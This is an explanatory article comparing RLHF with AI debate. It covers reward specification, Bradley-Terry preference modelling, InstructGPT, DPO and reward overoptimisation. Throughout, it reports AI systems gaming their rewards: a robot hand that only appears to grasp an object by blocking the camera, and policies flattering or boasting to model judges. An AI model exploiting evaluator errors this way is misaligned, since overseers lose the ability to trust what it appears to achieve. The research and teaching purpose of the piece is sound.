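# Learning complex goals from human preferences, compared with debate

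## Goals that are hard to write down

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and debate are both ways to train an AI system towards a goal that nobody can state as a formula. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the system's outputs and choose the better one, and the system is then trained to produce more of the kind they preferred. In debate, AI models argue about an output, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, then decides whether the output is good. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind made RLHF work with deep neural networks in 2017, on video games and simulated robots, and it has since become a regular stage in training large language models. OpenAI proposed debate in 2018.

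### A reward for cleaning a table

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduces the problem with the example of an engineer who wants a robot to learn to clean a table by reinforcement learning. This is a form of trial and error in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The program is learning a policy, which is a rule that turns each observation into an action (or, for a language model, a question into an answer). The algorithm adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible, usually counting later rewards a little less. The rewards are the only information the algorithm has about what the engineer wants.

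The engineer has to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings. These include camera pixels, joint angles and perhaps touch, but no sensor measures cleanliness. She therefore rewards something close, such as a camera image with no crumbs in it, and a robot that drops a napkin over the crumbs collects the full reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes several such rewards for a fictional office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its own vision, and one rewarded for each mess it removes can make new messes. Bleach use looks like a reasonable measure because a robot that uses more bleach has ordinarily cleaned more, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

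Amodei and colleagues argue that these mistakes have common causes that an engineer can't remove just by writing the formula more carefully. One is that the robot sees only part of the office. Another is that a measure of cleaning can be accurate while nobody is optimising it but stop being accurate once a learning algorithm does, which economists know as Goodhart's law. A third is that a reward for one thing leaves out everything else, so a robot rewarded for moving a box will knock over a vase in its path. The engineer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room contains many other things the robot might break.

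Patches of that kind can also cause new problems. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots learned from Robometer, a model that scores images of a robot's work, but Robometer also rewarded moving objects that the instruction did not name. The obvious patch, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on a task with drawers because successful attempts also nudged the neighbouring drawers. A less obvious patch worked better. After each attempt, the researchers copied the simulator's state, put the unnamed objects back where they had started, and had Robometer score the altered image. In one stacking set-up, three training runs with this reward raised success from 19% to 82%.

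*Cleanly-DINO* (2026) reports that a robot cannot learn to wipe a table directly as low-level movements without complex reward engineering. The researchers simplified the task so that the policy only picks four points in the camera image, and a fixed routine draws the cloth through them while pressing down with a force of 10 newtons. Some of the difficulty probably comes from controlling the arm rather than defining "clean", so this is weaker evidence that the goal is hard to write down than it first appears.

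Nor is a hand-written reward always out of reach. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints one for a backflip by a simulated robot:

reward = backward roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × (actions × velocities) + 0.05 × backward slide)

A hand-written reward formula can teach a robot to do a backflip, but it took two hours to write, and the resulting flip is less elegant than the one the same robot learned from less than an hour of human comparisons. Anyone watching the robot can see whether it did a backflip, but someone reading the formula would have trouble guessing that it described one.

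Researchers call the napkin and the poured-away bleach *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward by exploiting errors in the signal instead of doing better work. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines the idea precisely, using the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values these rooms being clean at 1, 1.5 and 3. She then prefers a clean kitchen, worth 3, to a clean attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together. A simpler reward that gives one point per room reverses this order, scoring the kitchen 1 and the other two rooms 2, so a robot with time for only one of these options will leave the kitchen dirty. In this setting, a stand-in reward can be hacked exactly when it ranks some pair of results in the opposite order to the true reward. A reward can therefore be wrong about amounts and still be safe, provided that it ranks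 all results in the right order. This is hard to ensure because they include results that nobody thought of when writing the reward.

### Who or what supplies the verdict

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on answers that a program can check, typically in mathematics, where the program compares the final answer with a key, and in coding, where it runs tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the subject by statisticians, describes the usual signal as a function that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This signal has little noise, but it can be sparse, because on a hard problem nearly every attempt earns 0 and the model must happen to produce a correct answer before it can learn from one. The review treats RLVR as a complement to RLHF because RLVR applies only where a program can check the output objectively,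 and even there it usually captures a narrow notion of quality. For example, checking that a proof is correct doesn't measure whether it is readable.

Checkers also make mistakes. A test that runs a program on ten inputs will pass a program that only stores the ten expected outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that training reinforces a wrong answer that the checker accepts just as it reinforces a correct one. Reward hacking can therefore also happen when the goal is precise and the judge is a program.

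When no program can check the work, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model to judge it. The training is otherwise the same kind as RLHF. One judge can cover many kinds of task, so engineers don't have to write a reward for each. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe how the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's systematic errors, for example by flattering the reader or boasting about the quality of its own answer. They expect this to get worse as that model becomes more capable than its judge.

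To find out whether a policy is fooling its judge, an experimenter needs to know the correct verdicts independently and withhold them from the judge. These verdicts are called the *ground truth*. Kenton and colleagues therefore trained their models on mathematics problems with an answer key, which they kept out of the debate training and used to track how far the judge's verdicts drifted from the correct ones. They acknowledge that this is an odd arrangement, since anyone with an answer key would simply train on it. The tasks for which people actually want a judge have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues' examples include summarising a very long document, open-ended research, and decisions that trade one value against another. Nearly all the experimental evidence on debate has the same limitation, because researchers test the method on questions with known answers in order to learn about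 questions without them.

### What people can show, recognise or neither

How much a person can help a machine learning system depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by difficulty.

The lowest level consists of tasks that people can demonstrate, such as labelling an image or using a robotic gripper to pick up a block. A parent can teach a child to tie a shoelace by doing it slowly while the child copies, without defining a good knot. A machine can learn such tasks by imitating recorded examples. Wiping a table belongs at this level if the robot's arm moves roughly as a human arm does. But Christiano and colleagues observe that a person may have no way to demonstrate the movement for a robot with many joints and an unfamiliar shape.

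The next level consists of tasks that people cannot perform but can judge by the result. Most diners could not cook a good fish soup, yet they can taste two and say which is better. Similarly, any human can see whether the robot landed its backflip upright, even though no human could work out the sequence of motor commands. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for goals like these.

The next level up consists of *hard-to-judge tasks*, on which a judge without help cannot reliably tell good work from bad. Suppose a mechanic tells a car owner that her gearbox needs replacing. She cannot do the repair herself, and she cannot tell from the bill or the gearbox whether the car needed it. Irving and colleagues distinguish two reasons a judge may be in this position. The behaviour may be too hard to understand without help, or an answer may look fine but contain a flaw too subtle for the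 judge to notice. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, gives two examples of such tasks, a program working in computer security and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

How hard a task is to judge depends on the judge and on what the judge can see, as well as on the task itself. People can normally tell whether a hand is holding an object. But in one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the human evaluators gave it credit. OpenAI made the task easier to judge by adding thick white lines to the picture, which let the evaluators estimate depth.

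### What it means to specify a goal

An engineer who writes a reward function states the goal explicitly, even if it is the wrong goal. In RLHF and debate, the judge's verdicts and the procedure for collecting them determine what the model is trained towards instead. That procedure includes the instructions, the number of seconds the judge has, the camera angle, and whether anyone has pointed out a flaw.

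In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a short instruction to human judges seems to have improved what a simulated robot learned. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences for each task, then compared pairs of clips lasting a second or two, taking three to five seconds on average to answer. For a robot called Ant, the instructions asked them to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. Ant then did significantly better on the task's official score than it did with artificial feedback computed from that same score, and the researchers attributed the difference to the instruction.

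Wording matters more when the question is about values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for psychologists and other researchers to study the people whose answers train AI systems, contrasts the question "Do you prefer A or B?" with "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" The same person may answer them differently. The article defines human values as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, after suitable correction by reflection. By that definition, answers to the second question may come closer to those values. The definition is contestable, and the article expresses doubt that reflection leads real people to one settled answer. The choice of procedure still matters because collecting more verdicts averages out only the judges' random errors. Any systematic error becomes part of the goal, and a policy that trains long enough will learn to exploit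 it.

### The two procedures

In RLHF, a person compares two of the policy's outputs side by side and picks the better one or calls a tie. In 2017 the outputs were video clips; for a language model they are answers to a prompt. Since a policy may need thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone could watch, a second network called the reward model learns from the comparisons to predict how highly the person would rate an output, and the policy trains on those predictions. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' behaviour. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the system as separating learning the goal from learning how to achieve it. The person sees only the outputs and must find any faults in them without help.

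Debate adds an opponent. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, a proposer offers a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and a judge reads both and decides. If the proposer's reward is *r*, the critic's is 1 − *r*. For example, when six of eight samples of the judge's verdict favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The original 2018 game is more symmetrical because both models state an answer and then take turns arguing, but one side's gain is still the other's loss. In both versions, the judge sees an output along with a case against it, made by a player that is rewarded for being persuasive.

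RLHF is like asking a car owner to compare two garages' reports on the same gearbox and choose the one that seems sounder. Debate adds a second mechanic, who is paid only if he convinces her that the first is wrong, and who can point to the specific part that isn't faulty. She makes the final judgment in both methods, but debate gives her different information and gives the second mechanic a reason to look for faults in the first one's claims. The two methods can also be combined. Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict human verdicts on debates, because people will not have time to judge every one.

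Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two of the three people who proposed debate, had also co-written the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons. They intended debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In a 2018 post, OpenAI described debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals, but cautioned that people might turn out to be poor judges even after the debaters have narrowed a dispute to its simplest point. A debater's reward depends only on the verdict, so a misleading objection that persuades the judge brings the same reward as a true one.

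## From comparisons to a learned reward

The method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in a game or simulator and learns to earn more reward from the reward model. The second takes short clips of the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person in pairs. The third trains the reward model on the comparisons collected so far. Because no process waits for another, the policy keeps training while the person compares clips, and its reward changes as new comparisons come in.

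### What the person sees

The clips were only a second or two long, whereas some earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole episodes (complete runs of a task). Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time.

A whole episode gives the person plenty of context, but if she prefers one episode to another, the reward model still has to learn which moments made the difference. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that judgements of single steps are easier to learn from but tedious for people to make. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results from single frames. The reward model learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. People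 also needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers looked for the shortest clip length at which viewing time had begun to increase in proportion to length.

Short clips work badly when a person can't tell from two seconds of play whether the agent is doing well. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests this may be why its method did poorly with human feedback on the Atari game Qbert. The problem is smaller with language models, because people usually compare two complete answers to the same prompt and the reward model gives each answer a single score.

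The person could also give each clip a mark out of ten. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent about which clip was better than about how good a clip was. A mark depends on the rater's idea of a normal performance, whereas in a comparison the rater judges the two clips against each other. But a comparison carries little information. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Tien and colleagues, who found that reward models trained on comparisons can easily reward the wrong feature of the behaviour. Ranking several outputs at once gives more information per question but takes more mental effort. It suits language tasks, where the rater has to read the context anyway.

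In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. But a program supplied both kinds of answer without error, so the test didn't measure whether people are more consistent when they compare clips than when they score them, which was the main reason for using comparisons.

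### Ties and "can't tell"

Raters compared two clips using four buttons: left, right, tie and "can't tell". For a task in which a robot balances a pendulum, the instructions told raters to expect many ties, when the pendulum had fallen over in both clips, and many "can't tells", when it had gone off the side of the screen.

The software stored each answer as a pair of weights. The chosen clip got a weight of 1 and the other got 0, while a tie gave each clip ½. Ties train the reward model to give the two clips similar scores, though they are less useful if they make up most of the data. The software discarded every "can't tell" answer. This avoids training on guesses, but the reward model learns nothing from the situations people found hardest to read. Some researchers leave out the tie button. Verma and colleagues, cited by Kaufmann and colleagues, argued that true ties are too rare to matter.

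### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from these answers, the reward model needs a rule that turns scores into predicted choices. Nearly all RLHF uses one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

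Only the difference between the scores matters. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A video clip's score is the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to each step.

Suppose the reward model gives one backflip clip a total of 3.0 and another 2.0. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73.1%. Training compares this prediction with the person's answer using the cross-entropy loss:

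loss = −[*w*(A) × ln P(A over B) + *w*(B) × ln P(B over A)]

Here *w*(A) and *w*(B) are the stored weights. If the person chose the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.313. If she chose the second, the loss is −ln 0.269, or 1.313. If she called a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.813, which training can lower to 0.693 by giving the clips equal scores. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss over all the comparisons.

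People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. The basic formula treats this as almost impossible when the gap in scores is large, so a single mistake can produce an enormous loss and distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 times the original plus 0.05, so 73.1% drops to 70.8% and no prediction exceeds 95%.

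| Reward gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scored clip | Loss if the person agrees | Loss if she disagrees | Prediction allowing for 10% random answers | Loss if she disagrees, with the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50.0% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 1.313 | 70.8% | 1.231 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 2.127 | 84.3% | 1.850 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 5.007 | 94.4% | 2.882 |

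The model learns the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose one option over another. Under the basic formula, if people choose A over B 73.1% of the time, the loss is lowest when the gap between their predicted rewards is exactly 1.0. If people always chose A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and the model could learn only which option they preferred. Christiano and colleagues limited this growth with a penalty on large network weights. They set aside some of the comparisons and adjusted the penalty so that the loss on this held-out set stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training data.

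### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted choices, so comparisons can't determine the constant. For example, scores of 103 and 102 predict the same choices as scores of 3 and 2. When people only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ from one prompt to the next, so an answer that scores 5 on one question may be worse than an answer that scores 2 on another. A score of zero also doesn't mean "acceptable", because the person has only said which output is better, not whether either is good.

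The constant can affect training if an episode can end early. If every step earns a positive reward, a robot that falls over receives no further reward, so it will learn to stay upright whatever people prefer. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because the endings revealed information about the goal. They also rescaled the learned rewards to average zero and have a fixed spread.

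Comparisons also cannot separate how strongly people prefer an option from how reliably they choose it. A reward gap of 1.0 predicts the same choices from one rater as a gap of 2.0 does from a rater half as sensitive to reward. Kaufmann and colleagues note that measuring a rater's reliability requires a calibration task whose reward the researcher already knows.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula. The first is that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The second is that a single number captures everything that matters about an output. The third is that the probability of choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their numbers. The fourth is that each comparison is independent of the others and of who answered it. According to the guide, real data often violate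 these assumptions, so researchers have developed extensions such as reward models with more than one dimension.

The assumptions are strict enough to test. If people prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C 73.1% of the time, each score gap is 1.0, so the gap between A and C is 2.0 and people must prefer A to C 88.1% of the time. If they prefer C to A instead, no set of scores can reproduce that circle of preferences, but training will still produce scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proved that with enough data these scores are the closest fit to people's actual choice rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If all three preferences in the circle are equally strong and all three pairs equally common, A, B and C get the same score. If most of the comparisons are between A and B,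 A scores higher than B, so the learned goal depends partly on which comparisons the researchers collected.

Adding up rewards over a clip also assumes that people judge clips by that sum. Suppose a robot arm starts at its target and drifts away in one clip, but starts far off and heads straight for the target in another. The first arm may spend more time near the target, but many people would prefer the second because it is doing the right thing. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a proposal by Knox and colleagues to score clips by regret, which is how far the actions fell short of the best available ones. Knox and colleagues proved that regret can identify the reward in cases where the sum cannot. But calculating regret requires knowing the best policy, which is what the training is supposed to find. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues dealt with some of this by telling raters of a robot-arm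 task that being near the target for a while and then far away was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout.

### Which pair to ask about next

Human answers are expensive, so it seems wasteful to ask people about pairs where the reward model can already predict the answer. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. If the models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% preference for the first clip, the answer will be evidence against at least one of them. If all three predict 50%, the pair may be a near-tie.

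Researchers disagree about whether to ask people about near-ties. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats them as the most informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that they are also the hardest for a person to judge and produce the answers closest to random. In the studies they review, choosing uncertain pairs often but not always beats choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues got better results on some tasks when they replaced their own selection rule with random choice.

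Recent experiments with language models give more reason for doubt. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers to each prompt from a pool of 30 models, used various rules to choose one pair per prompt, and had a large language model judge the pair. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of judgements with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Random pairs raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 0.046. The most uncertain pairs raised it by only 0.016, while two rules that favoured large predicted differences in quality raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. Melikidze and colleagues think that answers clearly different in quality give a less noisy training signal than two similarly good ones.

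The penalty for choosing uncertain pairs disappeared when the researchers trained reward models instead. Uncertain pairs gave a gain of 0.297 and random pairs 0.278, a difference too small for them to count as significant. One of the large-difference rules still gave the largest gain, 0.339.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gap. The rule gave no consistent improvement over random pairs in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each cycle took about 20 times as long, though it did prevent some training runs of one small model from collapsing. The result may differ from that of Melikidze and colleagues because Oh and colleagues took both answers from the policy itself, while Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with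 a weak one's. Random choice therefore looks like a sensible default when all the candidates come from one policy, and searching for clear contrasts is more likely to help when they come from many. Both teams used models as judges, so neither measured how much harder a near-tie is for a tired person to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that how informative a question is also depends on who answers it, so a researcher can choose the rater along with the pair.

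### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had an official reward, which they hid from the policy. This let them compare training on human answers, on answers from a program that always picked the clip with the higher official reward, and on the official reward itself.

Eight of the tasks used simulated robots, which had to run, swim, reach for a target or balance a pole. With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, they did slightly better than policies trained on the official reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, which made it easier to learn from. Human comparisons were between half as efficient and just as efficient as artificial ones, except on the Ant task, where they were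 better.

The seven Atari games were harder. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen, asked raters to play each game for five minutes, and then collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. Human answers usually did about as well as artificial ones or slightly worse, and often matched the results of 40% fewer artificial answers. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 artificial comparisons were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the policies improved but never matched it. With human feedback, the Qbert policy never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm. The algorithm rarely overtook a car by chance and so had little to learn from, whereas the raters gave credit for getting closer to overtaking.

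Each experiment with human raters took 30 minutes to five hours of the raters' time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons much further would save little. The $36 estimate applies to raters who can answer in a few seconds, and an expert checking a long proof would cost far more.

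They then taught three behaviours that had no official reward. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned the backflip from 900 comparisons and, according to OpenAI, about 70 hours of simulated practice. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught a car to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this. The method was designed for cases like these, but the evidence for them is weaker because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged success by watching the results. The evidence from the tests with official rewards is also limited, because each curve for human feedback shows a single training run, while the others average three or five.

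Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, using artificial answers throughout. Besides testing random pairs, single frames and true totals, they trained one reward model instead of three and removed the penalty on large weights. They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, which produced the strangest behaviour.

### Feedback before training or during it

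In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and each scores when the other misses. When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison before training began, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It kept rallies going indefinitely, repeating the same sequence of shots.

Clips recorded before training show a player making random moves, which often misses and rarely plays a long rally. Comparisons of these clips probably teach the reward model a good deal about losing points and little about anything else. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the early clips never showed, and the reward model may score them too high or too low. Leike and colleagues explain that the policy has an incentive to reach situations that are scored too high and stay in them. Even a few overestimates can therefore determine what the policy ends up doing.

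If a person keeps comparing clips during training, she will see the long rallies. She can prefer a clip in which the player wins the point, and the next update to the reward model then lowers the score of rallies that don't win it. More comparisons of beginners' play would not have the same effect, because they would include few long rallies.

The researchers wanted many comparisons early on, because a policy that trains against a useless reward model can learn habits that are hard to undo. On the robot tasks, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from the untrained policy, then gradually reduced the rate at which they asked for more, halving it by two million steps. On Atari, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new situations carried enough weight.

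Later work supports collecting feedback during training. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Abramson and colleagues in which a reward model updated in rounds produced better behaviour than one trained once. However, they also report McKinney and colleagues' finding that a reward model trained alongside one policy may fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. The corrections it received were for the first policy's mistakes, and a new policy can make different ones.

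The standard procedure for language models, however, treats the comparisons as a fixed dataset, as Melikidze and colleagues note. To keep the policy's answers close to the kind people have judged, it relies partly on a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model.

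## Training a model against the learned reward

Developers usually begin RLHF on a language model with a supervised stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people. The comparisons and the reinforcement learning come afterwards. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this procedure to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

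### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 on example answers to some 13,000 prompts. This supervised stage gives the policy a reasonable starting point, so people later choose between plausible answers.

Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons from one reading of the prompt. These comparisons overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, so they processed the comparisons from each prompt together. They also tested whether the reward model had only learned the habits of particular contractors. It correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not in its training data, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose rankings were. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time,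 so the choices were noisy.

The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy generated an answer, and the reward model gave it one score. The KL penalty penalised the policy at each token (a word or part of one) for diverging from the supervised model. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in one update.

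Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Contractors also preferred the final models to ones that had only imitated the example answers, so training on comparisons improved the answers beyond what imitation had achieved.

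Performance on some standard language tests fell, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the last stage of training. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. The researchers cautioned that the procedure trains the model to follow the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than human values in general.

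### The KL-penalised objective

For a given prompt, let *r*(*y*) be the learned reward for an answer *y*. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy gives that answer, and π₀(*y*) the probability that the starting model gives it. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average, over the policy's answers, of

*r*(*y*) − β × ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of moving away. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula:

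π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β) / *Z*

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, we can solve the formula for *r*(*y*) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β ln *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means π matches π\*.

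Suppose the starting model gives one answer, with reward 0, 80% of the time and another, with reward 1, 20% of the time. With β = 0.5, the first answer keeps its weight of 0.8 and the second gets 0.2 × exp(2), or 1.48. Dividing by the total of 2.28 gives the second answer a probability of 65%. With β = 0.2, the second answer's weight is 0.2 × exp(5), or 29.7, and its probability rises to 97%.

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt has no effect, because *Z* cancels it, so it doesn't matter here that comparisons leave this constant undetermined. *Z* is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it for a real language model. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the solution by sampling answers.

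### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this solution to remove the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives the reward under which a given policy would be the best one:

*r*(*y*) = β × ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) + β × ln *Z*

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers to a prompt have the same *Z*, so it disappears. If a person preferred answer A to answer B, the gap in reward is

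gap = β × [ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))]

Training puts this gap into the same cross-entropy loss that a reward model uses.

In the example with β = 0.5, the best policy gives the two answers probabilities of 65% and 35%. The gap is 0.5 × [ln(0.65/0.20) − ln(0.35/0.80)] = 1.0, which equals the original difference in rewards. Each step of DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs the policy currently ranks incorrectly.

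DPO needs one fewer stage of training, and the policy does not have to generate any answers while it learns. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at summarising and at answering single questions.

A drawback of standard DPO is that it cannot learn from unlabelled prompts. InstructGPT's reward model could score new answers to thousands of prompts that nobody had labelled, whereas standard DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset. Those answers normally come from the starting model, so the comparisons become less representative of the policy's answers as it changes. Feedback collected in advance caused the endless rallies in Pong for the same reason. Online versions of DPO address this by repeatedly sampling new pairs of answers from the current policy and having a judge compare them.

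### When reward rises and quality falls

As the policy moves away from the kind of answers people compared, the learned reward keeps rising, but true quality improves at first and then falls. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates it with three possible answers. The starting model gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a score for some irrelevant feature. Suppose that only the bad answer has this feature, with a score of 1. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the formula for the best policy gives these results:

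| | Chance of the bad answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Best policy, β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With the stronger penalty, the policy mostly replaces the middling answer with the good one. With the weaker penalty, it gives the bad answer most of the time. An engineer who checked the reward model on the starting model's answers could easily miss the problem, because the starting model gives the bad answer only one time in fifty.

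In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models. Asking people to judge quality throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained and tested smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. They used two optimisation methods, PPO and best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

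Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold scores, measured relative to the starting model's average, closely followed two curves:

best-of-N: *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: *d* × (*a* − *b* × ln *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, *a* describes the early gains and *b* how quickly the reward model's errors cancel them. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and at twice that distance the chosen answers are no better than the starting model's. The researchers proposed this curve based on results with N up to 1,000, then confirmed it with N up to 60,000.

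Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The KL penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model but did not improve quality at any given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

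The gold model could not reproduce every mistake that people make. In OpenAI's earlier experiment, a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, and the human judgments were wrong. No comparison between two reward models would reveal that error.

DPO also has this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern when a system only selects among finished answers.

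Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of collecting more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. Leaving out constants, the largest achievable improvement grows as

√(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*)

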